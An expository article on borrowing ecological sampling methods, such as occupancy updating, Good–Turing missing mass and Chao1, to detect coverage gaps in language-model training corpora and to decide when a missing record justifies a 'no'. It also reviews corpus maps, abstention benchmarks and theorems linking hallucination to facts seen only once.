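# Teaching language models to recognize gaps in their training data: methods from ecological sampling

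## When a missing record is evidence, and when it is not

Large language models learn mostly from text, which covers the world unevenly. Suppose someone asks a model whether a market town of 20,000 people in southern Chad has a public library. The training data might contain a census row for the town, a line in a gazetteer and a few news reports about flooding, none of which mentions a library. A model that answers "no" on that basis may well be wrong, because these sources would be unlikely to mention a library even if the town had one. For a town of the same size in Massachusetts, the training data probably include council minutes, school newsletters and a local paper. If none of those mentioned a library, that would be much stronger evidence that the town didn't have one.

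*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem of missing records in knowledge bases, the large databases of facts, such as Wikidata, that question-answering programs use. If such a program answers "no" when asked whether Harvard has a physics department, the reason may be only that nobody entered it. Ecologists face the same problem because species records pile up near roads and towns, where people go. They have methods for measuring sampling effort, which is how much people searched a place or subject, whatever they found, and for estimating what the searchers missed. Applied to language models, such methods might help find coverage gaps, which are places, languages, groups or topics on which the training data hold too little for a missing record to be informative. A model should be able to answer questions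 about these by saying that it has too little data to tell.

### What people write down

Ecologists call records presence-only data when they show where a species was found but not where people searched without finding it. *Bayesian Modeling and MCMC Computation in Linear Logistic Regression for Presence-only Data* (2013) uses a definition from the ecologists Pearce and Boyce, which specifies "no reliable data where the species was not found". Collections of pressed plants are a typical example. According to *Herbarium data*, botanists often note failed searches, but these notes seldom reach the shared database, so a lack of specimens from a place does not imply that the plant is absent there.

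Volunteers who report a plant pest tend to leave out the visits where they found nothing, so you can't tell from the sightings alone what share of sites have the pest. *The role of passive surveillance and citizen science in plant health* gives an example in which volunteers send in 100 sightings. If they inspected 1,000 sites, the pest is at about 10% of them, but if they inspected 100,000, it is at 0.1%.

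A text corpus is similar in that it rarely records absences. People rarely publish a page to say that they looked for a library in a small town in Chad and found none. Exceptions include a guidebook's remark that a town has no railway station, or an official register of every public library in a country. Similarly, birdwatchers can mark a list on the website eBird as complete, which makes a species' absence from it informative. *The power of citizen science to advance fungal conservation* proposes the same for mushroom records, along with a field for the time spent and the experience of the people looking, but most web text has no such field.

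How often people write about a thing is also a poor guide to how often it occurs, a distortion that Gordon and Van Durme named reporting bias in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*. *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models* (2022) recounts that news text mentions plane crashes far more than motorcycle crashes, though motorcycle crashes may be more common. In Google's corpus of books, "green banana" appears much more often than "yellow banana" because everybody knows that bananas are yellow. Likewise, few writers have a reason to mention an ordinary branch library, even in a town with plenty of text about it.

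*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) found that very large models of the time, PaLM-540B and GPT-3 davinci, had started to overcome reporting bias about typical colours, such as the colour of bananas. However, *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) found that models trained on captioned images reason poorly about the kinds of information that people leave out of captions, though better instructions led caption writers to include more of it. The improvement on colours may also not carry over to towns, because a model can infer the colour of bananas from a lot of other text, while very little other text bears on whether a particular town has a library.

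### Updating on silence

We can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a missing record should lower the probability that a thing is present. Let ψ (psi) be the prior probability that the thing is present, before anyone looks. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that one look records the thing if it is there. Let K be the number of looks, all of which found nothing.

If the thing is present, K independent looks all miss it with probability (1 − p)^K. If it is absent, they find nothing for certain. So silence can come about in two ways: the thing is there and everyone missed it, with probability ψ(1 − p)^K, or it is not there, with probability 1 − ψ. The probability of presence after the silence is the share that belongs to "there and missed":

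P(present) = ψ(1 − p)^K / (1 − ψ + ψ(1 − p)^K)

Wintle, Walshe and colleagues, in *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, set out a rule for how much failing to find a species in a wildlife survey should lower the probability that it is present. Suppose that probability starts at ψ = 0.5 and ten looks find nothing. If p, the chance of detecting the species in one look when it is present, is 0.3, the chance of missing it ten times in a row is about 0.028, and the probability of presence drops to 2.7%. If p is 0.01, ten misses are likely whether or not the species is present, and the probability drops only to 47%.

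| Prior ψ | After ten empty looks, p = 0.3 | After ten empty looks, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.15% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.7% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 89% |

Solving the rule for K gives the number of empty looks that would justify a "no". Starting from even odds, 9 empty looks reduce the chance of presence to 5% at p = 0.3, but 293 are needed at p = 0.01.

Every search that finds nothing lowers the probability of presence, as long as the probability of detection, p, is above zero and presence was uncertain to begin with. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore logically wrong. It is still good practical advice about thinly documented places, because a fall from 50% to 47% is too small a change to act on.

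People also make mistakes when they ignore the prior, which is the probability, before any survey, that the species is present. Wintle and colleagues take a species that one survey of an occupied site detects half the time, and suppose that six surveys find nothing. The chance of six misses at an occupied site is 1.6%. The chance that the species is there depends on the prior as well. It is about 0.5% if the species lives at one in four comparable sites, and nearly 5% if it lives at three in four. Reading the 1.6% as the chance that the species is there is the inverse fallacy, which confuses the probability of finding nothing if the species is present with the probability that it is present if nothing is found.

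Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, describe two identical islands where managers have put out poison for rats, covering one island fully and leaving large gaps on the other. If equally thorough searches find no rats on either, confidence that the rats are gone should still be higher for the fully baited island. By their figures, a manager who is 50% sure of success before the search needs a 90% chance of detecting any survivors to be more than 90% sure after finding none, while one who starts at 80% needs only a 60% chance.

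For the town in Chad, ψ would be estimated from comparable towns. If nearly all of them have a library, it would take many records about the town that don't mention one to justify a "no". For a particle accelerator, ψ is tiny, so "almost certainly not" is a fair answer even without any local records.

A missing record can be strong evidence of absence when the search was thorough. For *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey*, Waddle, Grear and colleagues (2020) swabbed wild amphibians for a fungus that kills salamanders in Europe. They took 11,189 samples at 594 sites, nearly all in the United States, and did not detect it. Under most of the assumptions they tried about how common the fungus might be, the probability that it was present at the sampled sites was close to zero. The exception was a fungus present at many sites but on very few animals at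 each, because most swabs would then be taken from uninfected animals. If one animal in ten carries the fungus and a swab detects it on three out of four carriers, each swab has only a 7.5% chance of finding it. Similarly, a corpus may contain hundreds of documents about a town but hardly any of the kind that would mention a library, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the town has none.

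K can also be too high. Wintle and colleagues assume that visits are independent, but web pages often are not. Ten sites that copied the same business directory count as only one visit. At ψ = 0.5 and p = 0.3, one visit that finds nothing leaves a 41% chance of presence, while ten independent visits would leave 2.7%. The rule also assumes that every recorded presence is genuine, which is optimistic for web data.

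All of these tests concern frogs, salamanders and rats. Applying the rule to a training corpus is so far an inference from ecology. It requires a workable definition of a "look" (perhaps a document with some reason to mention the thing) and estimates of p and ψ from repeated looks.

### Unlisted: false or unknown

In database design, the two extreme policies for missing records are the closed-world assumption, which treats anything the database does not list as false, and the open-world assumption, which treats it as unknown. Razniewski and colleagues illustrate both with a small table about Marie Curie that lists her as a citizen of Poland. Under either assumption, she was a Polish citizen. Whether she was an Australian citizen is "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world one. The closed-world answer happens to be right here, but the table also omits her Nobel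 Prize in Chemistry, so the same assumption would wrongly imply that she never won it.

The closed-world assumption suits a payroll database, because the company knows all its employees. The open-world assumption suits something like Wikidata, but it means the program can never answer "no" to anything. In the updating rule, the closed-world assumption sets p to 1, so a single search that finds nothing is enough to establish absence. The open-world assumption behaves as though p were 0, so finding nothing leaves the prior unchanged.

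One compromise, the partial completeness assumption, is that if a database lists at least one value for a property, it lists them all. Razniewski and colleagues report that this is often true in practice, but it fails in their own example, where the table gives two of Curie's awards and leaves out the chemistry prize. A safer method is to have people state which lists are complete, as some film databases do for casts.

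Completeness also depends on the question. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) asks whether any paper in any track of a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. It presents the same list of titles, none of which contains the phrase, under different descriptions. If the list is the official index of the whole conference, the answer is "no". If it is the top 20 results of a keyword search, the answer is "unknown". The answer is also "unknown" if the list is a complete index of only the main track, because the question covers every track. The paper calls an unsupported "no" over-closure and a needless "unknown" under-closure. Language models from three families make both errors.

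In those tests, the prompt describes the source's coverage. A model answering from its training about the town in Chad has no such description. The scheme is also stricter than the updating rule, because without complete coverage the right label is always "unknown", however unlikely the thing may be. That makes sense for a drug's list of contraindications but would be pedantic for the particle accelerator.

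### Measuring confidence and abstention

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If it states 80% confidence in each of 100 answers about town libraries, about 80 of them should be correct.

Abstention means declining to answer, or saying that the answer is unknown, as in "I can't tell whether that town has a library."

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking as the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. If a model scores towns by how likely they are to have a library, an AUROC of 0.9 means that the town with a library scores higher in 90% of random pairs of one town with a library and one without.

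A model can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC. In a region where 60% of towns have a library, a model that assigns 60% to every town is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.5. Conversely, halving all the scores of a model that ranks well makes its calibration much worse but doesn't change its AUROC.

Abstention rates also need careful interpretation. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, invented 62,411 plausible names for things that do not exist, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival", and asked models about them. Six small open models treated the things as real 16% of the time when asked whether they exist, and 33% of the time when asked what the names mean. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a 2026 model from Google, supplied a meaning for 42% of a sample of invented terms. The small models that abstained most on invented things also tended to abstain more on common, real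 ones, so some of their abstentions on invented things may reflect a general reluctance to answer.

### Three reasons for having no answer

If the model abstains when asked about the library, the library may not exist. It may also exist but have a thin record, because nobody wrote about it or because the pages never reached the training data. Or the training data may contain a page about it that the model did not learn, or learned but cannot recall.

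Models' outward behaviour differs little between things that do not exist and real things with a thin record. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, Jung and Gonen found that abstention on invented things correlated strongly with abstention on rare real things (0.78), and much less with abstention on common ones (0.31). They welcome this because it means tests can use invented names in place of rare ones. But it is discouraging for anyone who wants a model to answer "no" about invented things and "too thin to say" about rare ones.

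Their benchmark makes a closed-world assumption: it counts a name as non-existent if it has no exact match in Dolma, a public corpus of 3.4 billion documents. When they checked a subset by web search, 4.6% of the names appeared to exist, and removing those did not change the findings. The assumption is tolerable for names spliced together at random, because their ψ is very low. The same filter could mislabel far more names if it were applied to small-town libraries.

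*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines failures of learning and recall in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the answer and checked whether it could supply the rest. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked ordinary questions without the passage. The strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. When allowed to reason first, they failed to recall 11–12%. The models did worst on obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth. It could directly recall 63% of the stored facts from the obscure pages and 85% of those from the popular ones.

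So when a strong model fails to answer a question about an obscure fact on Wikipedia, it often has learned the fact but can't recall it, and extra reasoning can recover some of these facts. Every fact in that study has a Wikipedia page, however, so the study doesn't measure how often a model fails because no page exists. That seems the more likely reason when the question is about a library in a small Chadian town.

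Web search is an obvious remedy for both, and Jung and Gonen observed that it often helps chatbots abstain when asked about invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. They also warn that in languages other than English, searches may return too few matches for things that do exist. A search is one more look, and its p, the chance of finding something that exists, may be very low in a language with little text online.

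The updating rule can account for all of this if p is the product of three chances: that somebody wrote about the library, that the page reached the training data, and that the model recalls it. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, p is 0.18. Waddle and colleagues similarly multiply the share of infected animals by the chance that a swab works, but applying this step to language models is an inference that the studies of abstention and recall did not test. It implies that asking one model the same question ten times does not give ten independent looks, because repetition may recover a fact that the model stored but failed to recall the first time, but cannot recover one that nobody wrote down.

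## Mapping how heavily a training corpus covers each place, language and group

Knowing how much people searched helps in interpreting a missing record. Ecologists first estimate this by dividing a map into cells and counting the records of all species in each one. In 2021, a group of ecologists did this with 742 million records of 374,900 animal species, on land and at sea. Fewer than 7% of the cells, each 5 km across, contained any records. On land, at least 80% of the records for every group of animals came from within 2.5 km of a road.

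Coverage has grown since then, though less than the total number of records might suggest. In *Understanding the adequacy and representativeness of species distribution data*, Hughes, Demirel and colleagues examined the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), the largest shared database of species records, which held 3.13 billion records in July 2025. The share of 5 km cells with at least one record rose from 6.2% in 2015 to 15.5% in 2025. But about half of those cells had five records or fewer, and only a quarter of them, or about 4% of all cells, had 50 or more.

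Cell size matters as much as the threshold. A separate database of ocean records covers 1% of the ocean when the cells are 1 km across and 25% when they are 11 km across.

### Assigning web pages to places

Each cell in a map of a text corpus can be a combination of region, language and topic. The largest example so far is *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026), which maps all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web pages for training language models. Those collections sort pages by language but not by place, so they group Arabic pages from Egypt with those from Morocco.

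The first step is to assign each page to a country using only its web address. The researchers took a sample of archived web pages and looked for signs of a country, such as an address ending in .fr, a "/uk/" within the address, or the page's declared language settings. They added up these signs for each website, giving more weight to signs that agreed, and made a table of 1.3 million sites and parts of sites whose signs pointed clearly enough to one country.

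A program then went through all 30.9 billion addresses. It first checked whether the address named a country outright, as in "country=ca". If not, it looked for the most specific match in the table, so pages under pwc.com/uk could be assigned to Britain even though the company's site serves the whole world. If the table had no match, the program looked for other country codes in the address and finally checked the domain ending. It ignored endings popular with foreign companies, such as Tuvalu's .tv and Anguilla's .ai.

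This assigned a country to 25.6% of the documents. English pages were especially hard to place, probably because so many of them are on .com sites. When the researchers expanded from a sample of the English pages to the full set, they could assign a country to only about 19% of the added pages. A low count for an English-speaking country may therefore mean only that its websites have addresses that don't identify the country.

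The countries the program did assign are also uncertain. If an Egyptian recipe in Arabic is on a French server under a .com address, it isn't obvious which country should get it. Al Ghussin and colleagues compared their labels with the server's location and with the country the page declares. Even the labels they were most confident in matched the server's country 22% of the time and the declared country 41% of the time. All three agreed for only 9% of addresses. These figures show that a web address is only loosely tied to a place, but they aren't error rates, because each clue measures something different.

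For factual questions, it also matters that a page's address shows where it was published, not what it is about. A Paris newspaper's report on flooding in southern Chad, for example, counts towards France. An alternative is to search the text for place names. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) does this with image captions to assign captioned images to countries. Searching for place names introduces other errors, because a word like "Chad" can also be a man's first name.

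Neither method identifies social groups. Al Ghussin and colleagues warn against treating their region labels as evidence of who wrote a page or which community it represents. To map how well a corpus covers nomadic herders in Chad, for example, researchers would need to search it directly for text about them.

### Sorting the pages by topic

A country can have plenty of text about football and almost none about public services, so a useful map also needs to show topics. Al Ghussin and colleagues worked with locales, their term for one language in one country, such as Chichewa in Malawi. They kept the 5,954 locales with at least 500 usable documents and took up to 10,000 documents from each.

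The researchers used software to convert each document into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for documents with similar meanings, and to group each locale's documents into at most 200 topics. Merging near-duplicates left 801,344 topics. The researchers matched these to 14 broad cultural categories, such as knowledge, artifacts, and norms and morals, and had a language model check nearly all the matches. Each cell on the map is one category in one place and counts as covered if it has at least 50 documents.

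The coarse version of the map has 266 cells, one for each combination of 19 regions and 14 categories, and all of them passed. The finer version uses locales instead of regions. The researchers also catalogued 277 benchmarks, or tests for language models, that deal with culture. In 7.7% of the finer cells, they found fewer than 50 documents and no benchmark. This was true of all 14 categories for Chichewa in Malawi, which has only 546 documents, an average of 39 per category.

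People find these categories hard to apply. Two annotators sorted the same 100 topics with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They never agreed on a category for 15 topics. For the other 85, the final automatic label matched theirs only 22% of the time.

The coarse result holds despite these labeling errors. The researchers randomly changed the labels to reflect that error rate, repeated this 1,000 times under each of several sets of assumptions, and found all 266 cells covered every time. This level of coverage is easy to reach, though, because a world region with millions of web pages will have 50 on almost any broad theme.

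The 7.7% is much more sensitive to how topics are assigned to categories. In the published map, every topic contributes a little to all 14 categories, so pages about restaurants add to the count for morals. If each topic counts only toward its best category, the share of cells with neither text nor a benchmark rises from 7.7% to 37.6%, and the share with fewer than 50 documents, with or without a benchmark, rises from 9.6% to 51.5%.

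None of the 14 categories is about public services, so the map can't show how well the corpus covers libraries in Chad. The grouping step could probably work for that if categories such as local government, schools and business replaced the cultural ones. Al Ghussin and colleagues did not try this.

### How a sample created a gap in the Caribbean

An earlier version of the same map showed several regions with blind spots, meaning cells with neither text nor benchmarks. Every cell for the Caribbean was blank. A developer who trusted that map might have trained a model to say that too little had been recorded about Caribbean culture to answer questions about it.

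The blank cells came mostly from the way the researchers had sampled the corpus. They had used every page in other languages but only about one in 50 English pages, and much of the Caribbean's web text is in English. When they repeated the count with every page, the region's English documents rose from 1.4 million to 66.5 million and the regional blind spots disappeared. The region's other main languages stayed at 3.6 million documents, about 5% of the new total.

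| Region | English documents, sample | English documents, full corpus | Share of full corpus in the region's non-English main languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 1.4 million | 66.5 million | 5% |
| Oceania | 13.8 million | 719 million | under 1% |
| Central America | 372,000 | 18.8 million | 60% |
| Middle Africa | 449,000 | 20.5 million | 5% |
| Central Asia | 85,000 | 4.7 million | 76% |

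The earlier map presumably also used a stricter measure of coverage, because even the sample had 1.4 million English documents from the Caribbean, far more than 50 per category.

Sampled counts are least reliable for cells with little text. Suppose a full corpus has exactly 50 documents on a subject and someone keeps each document with a probability of 1 in 50. The sample will have one of them on average, but the chance that it has none is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Multiplying the sample's counts by 50 gives a fair estimate for large cells, but a cell with 50 documents can get the same estimate of zero as an empty one.

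Whether such a gap is an artefact depends on what the map is for. The blank Caribbean was wrong as a description of the web, but the gap would be real for a model trained on that same reduced sample, because it would be trained on 50 times less English text from the Caribbean. Developers often use some sources more heavily than others, so the map should describe the mixture that the model trains on, including any repeated documents.

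Some local gaps also remained after the recount. French in Saint-Martin, a Caribbean territory, has 562 documents, and 10 of its 14 categories lack both text and benchmarks. Middle Africa, the United Nations region that includes Chad, passed the regional test largely because of English pages. Chad's official languages are French and Arabic, so those pages probably include little local news from a Chadian market town.

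### Languages without models

Another way to look for neglected languages is to count the models people have built for them. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted models for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models and datasets, and found none for 2,171 of them. Chittagonian, with about 13 million speakers, had one. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million. The differences between languages grew from 2020 to 2025.

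These counts measure developers' effort, which is only loosely related to the amount of text. Occhini and colleagues point out that a model on the site doesn't necessarily work well. Many models also list dozens or hundreds of languages, which makes rare languages look better served than they are. When the researchers counted only models and datasets that each cover a single language, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, rose from 0.910 to 0.966.

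The opposite error is to infer a coverage gap from a lack of models, since a language can have text but no models. Occhini and colleagues identified 597 languages that have fewer than three models or other language tools but appear ready for more. These languages often have web text, translated documents or a Bible. A Bible translation doesn't close a coverage gap, however, because it may teach a model a good deal of grammar but no local facts, such as which towns have libraries.

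### Do models' outputs follow the map?

A map of the training data would be more useful if it predicted how a model behaves. Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, tested this for countries. They prompted ten models, including several sizes of GPT-2, with 955 variations on "I live in" and recorded the probability each model gave to each of 127 countries as the next words. They then compared these probabilities with each country's share of the world's English speakers.

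"Geographic Erasure in Language Generation" defines a country as erased if its share of the world's English speakers is more than three times the probability that a model gives it. Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda were erased in all ten models tested. GPT-2 assigned "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

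To measure the total amount of erasure, they added up the following quantity over the erased countries, where p_true is the country's real share and p is the model's probability:

p_true × log(p_true / p)

If a country has 10% of English speakers and a model gives it 2%, it would add 0.10 × log(5), or about 0.16. A smaller country that the model underrates by the same factor would add less.

For GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, the total was 0.46. The researchers then counted how often each country's name appeared in the Pile, the model's training corpus, giving extra weight to documents the model saw more than once. When they used those counts in place of the real population shares, the total fell to 0.08. The model's probabilities were thus much closer to the frequency of country names in its training data than to the number of English speakers. Schwöbel and colleagues describe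 this as a correlation because they did not retrain a model on different data to see whether its outputs changed.

Those models are now several generations old. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, found similar unevenness in data for image models. Across five collections of captioned images, a country's share of mentions correlated with its share of world GDP, at 0.78 on average. The United States came first in four collections and Iceland in the fifth. These results don't show whether current chatbots follow mention counts as closely as GPT-NeoX did.

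The 2023 test also measures how readily a model names a country rather than how much it knows about it. A model that rarely continues "I live in" with "Chad" may still answer questions about Chad correctly. The researchers also had to leave out countries with no figures for English speakers, many of them in central Africa, so the test had a coverage gap there.

### Choosing the cells and the threshold

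Using such a map to decide when a model may answer "no" requires choosing how finely to divide the world. This use is so far an inference from ecology, because Al Ghussin and colleagues mapped a corpus but did not use the map to train or test a model.

Language alone is too coarse a unit for mapping coverage, because countries that share a language can differ in the topics their text covers. Al Ghussin and colleagues measured these differences on a scale from 0, for identical mixes of topics, to 1, for mixes with nothing in common. Arabic from Egypt and Arabic from Morocco were 0.079 apart. Random halves of the text from a single locale were usually less than 0.002 apart, so the difference between the two countries is small but much larger than chance variation. World regions are also too coarse, because text from neighbouring countries can hide a shortage of text from Chad. But if each cell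 of the map is a single town, nearly all the cells will be empty, and the map will be little help in comparing how well towns are covered. A sensible precaution is to draw the map at several scales and check which gaps appear in all of them.

The threshold should depend on the question. Fifty documents show that a corpus has some text on a subject, but they may be too few for a missing mention to be informative. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a town has a library, and each document about the town has a 1% chance of mentioning the library if it exists. Under the updating rule, 50 independent documents with no mention lower the probability of a library from 50% to 38%. If the chance of a mention is 0.1% per document, the probability falls only to 49%.

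Setting the threshold from the detection probability would therefore be better. One might estimate that probability from how often text about similar towns mentions their libraries. A document count also can't measure how much the documents leave out, but Good–Turing estimates are designed to.

### Counting documents or independent sources

A document count can badly overstate how many independent observations a corpus contains. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, 34% of locales get more than half of their documents from a single website. For 83 locales, every document comes from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations. Such a locale could meet a minimum document count while containing almost no local writing.

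Species maps can also make a place look better covered than it is. Some of the apparent coverage of the Southern Ocean comes from electronic tags on elephant seals, which produce many records of very few animals. Hughes and colleagues warn that such data fill in the map without showing what other species live in the area. *Global and national trends, gaps, and opportunities* (Oliver, Meyer and colleagues, 2021) found that for some species groups and regions, enormous growth in records had added little new knowledge.

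One correction would borrow a formula that ecologists use to measure species diversity. It divides 1 by the sum of the squares of each website's share of the documents. If one site supplies half the documents and 50 others supply 1% each, the result is 1 / (0.25 + 0.005), or about 3.9, so the 51 websites count as about four equally large ones. Copied text would reduce the number further. Al Ghussin and colleagues report how concentrated each locale is but do not adjust their coverage counts for it, so the usefulness of this correction for text is untested.

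### Corpora that outsiders cannot inspect

All of these maps require access to the training data, so they can be made for open corpora. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) audits six of them, including Wikipedia and several large web collections, for their balance of American and British English. The companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish their training data, so outsiders can only use an open corpus as a stand-in. This is reasonable for ordinary web pages but less so for licensed books, newspaper archives and private data, which could fill some gaps and leave others.

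Ecologists face this problem when governments do not share their species records. Malaysia and Thailand have national databases whose contents rarely reach shared ones, so places that look unexplored in the shared databases may have good records. South Korea's coverage in GBIF rose from 26% to almost 100% between 2015 and 2025, partly because government agencies digitised existing data.

AI companies could make similar progress by publishing the number of documents and independent websites for each place, language and topic, without releasing any text. Al Ghussin and colleagues showed that this is practical by releasing their labels without redistributing the pages.

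## Estimating how much a corpus has missed from the facts it states only once

Ecologists use the number of species a survey recorded only once to estimate how much the survey missed. Computer scientists have since used the same statistic to explain why language models make things up.

### Corbet's butterflies

In the early 1940s, a naturalist named Corbet came home from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya with a table of how often he had caught each species. As Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu recount in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2016), he had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on up to 6 species that he had caught 15 times. He asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. The answer comes from adding and subtracting the numbers in the table:

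118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

To see why this works, suppose a species enters the traps λ times in two years on average. The chance that Corbet missed it in the first two years and would catch it in the next two is e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)). As a series, this is e^(−λ) × (λ − λ²/2 + λ³/6 − …). Its terms are the chances of catching the species exactly once, twice, three times and so on in the first two years, with alternating signs. Adding up over all species gives the expected number caught once, minus the number caught twice, plus the number caught three times, and so on.

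A simpler problem is to estimate the missing mass, the probability that the next draw from a source is something not yet seen in the sample, such as a butterfly of a new species. The Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of singletons (species recorded exactly once) divided by the total number of records.

A butterfly picked at random from the collection is the only specimen of its species with probability equal to the number of singletons divided by the total number of butterflies. The next butterfly caught has almost the same chance of belonging to a new species, so this fraction estimates the missing mass. Corbet's table accounts for 2,029 butterflies, which gives a missing mass of 118/2,029, or 5.8%. The true figure is lower, because the table leaves out species that he caught more than 15 times.

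### Judging whether a site is well surveyed

Ecologists often plot the number of species found against the number of records. This accumulation curve is steep at first and flattens as new species become harder to find. *On species richness and rarefaction* shows that the curve's slope at any point is the missing mass, so if one record in 20 still adds a species, the missing mass is 5%.

GBIF describes a program called KnowBR that uses these slopes to find well-surveyed areas. Its developers tried it on GBIF's bee records, using cells one degree across. Only 18% of land cells had any bee records with coordinates. The slope was below 0.01, or one new species per 100 records, in fewer than 1% of cells.

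Sample coverage is 1 minus the missing mass. Researchers can calculate it for each part of a survey, as *The Herpetofauna Present in the Province of Pastaza in Ecuador* did for reptiles and amphibians in six habitats, including primary forest and the grounds of buildings. Similarly, researchers could estimate coverage separately for each region or language in a corpus.

A survey can have high sample coverage and still miss many species, because common species account for most of the records. *From 153-year-old records to contemporary discoveries* reported 50 land snail species from 33 plots on a Malaysian hill, 18 of them found in only one plot. Sample coverage was 92.3%, but extrapolating to more plots gave an expected 94 species. The survey had probably missed almost half the species, each of them rarely encountered.

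Ecologists often estimate the number of missing species with a formula called Chao1, which *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* sets out. If f₁ species were seen once and f₂ were seen twice, at least about f₁²/(2f₂) were missed. For Corbet's butterflies, this minimum is 118²/148, or about 94. According to *Constructing a lower-bound estimate of the global number of insect species*, even the best methods can't give an accurate total when many rare species remain undetected.

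### Two groups of towns

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 mentions of public libraries in each of two groups of towns. In group A, 50 libraries are mentioned only once, compared with 400 in group B. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of libraries | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Libraries mentioned once | 50 | 400 |
| Libraries mentioned twice | 25 | 150 |
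| Libraries mentioned more often | 100 | 50 |
| Missing mass | 5% | 40% |
| Libraries missed, at least | 50 | 533 |
| Share of all libraries found, at most | 78% | 53% |

If the corpus grew, about 1 in 20 new mentions in group A would name a library not already in the corpus, compared with about 2 in 5 in group B. Counting mentions alone would make the two groups look equally well covered.

By the Chao1 formula, the corpus has missed at least 50 of group A's 225 libraries, or 22%. The chance that it has missed a real library is therefore higher than group A's missing mass of 5%. At even prior odds, the updating rule then leaves at least an 18% chance that an unmentioned town in group A has a library, which is too high for a firm "no" even though group A has the lower missing mass. For group B, the chance is at least 32%.

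The estimate of missing mass also has random error, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of mentions. With 1,000 mentions, the error is typically a few percentage points or less, so the difference between 5% and 40% is too large to be explained by chance. Ten mentions would be far too few for a reliable estimate.

### Why a calibrated model makes things up

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that under certain conditions a model must hallucinate at a rate close to the share of singletons, or facts stated only once, in its training data. They call these facts monofacts. The theorem applies to arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody could work out from other facts.

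In its simplest form, the result holds with at least 99% probability for n training documents:

hallucination rate ≥ share of singletons − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Calibration here applies to what the model generates rather than to its stated confidence. If a calibrated model generates each statement in a set with the same probability, the average probability of those statements in the source is also the same. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards this kind of calibration.

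The proof starts from the missing mass, which is the probability that new text from the source states a fact the training data did not include. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements about the same total probability as the source does. Nothing in the training data shows which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If half of all posts about lunch state a fact that appears nowhere else, about half of the lunch posts a calibrated model writes will be false.

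Kalai and Vempala also showed that the bound can't be made much stronger. They describe a simple model that repeats facts from its training data most of the time and otherwise picks an unseen statement at random. With the right mix, the model is nearly calibrated, and its hallucination rate is no higher than the share of singletons.

The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one fact, that all the training data are true, and that the documents are independent draws from a source that never changes. It also assumes that, given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. As Kalai and Vempala acknowledge, real training data contain duplicates and come from a changing world. The theorem also does not explain why models invent book and article titles, since most real titles appear many times.

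### Models that can say "I don't know"

The 2024 theorem is about models that write text without a prompt. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer questions and may abstain. Their version counts the questions that the training data answer exactly once, ignoring any "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound for N training examples is:

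error rate ≥ share of singletons − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration

E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. For birthdays it is 364, so 2/E is negligible. But a question such as "Does this town have a library?" has only one wrong answer, so 2/E is 2 and the bound falls below zero. The singleton result therefore gives no minimum error rate for yes-or-no questions about whether something exists. It is better suited to questions such as "When was the library's director born?" The paper has a separate theorem for multiple-choice questions, but it depends on how well the model can tell right answers from wrong ones and doesn't allow for abstention.

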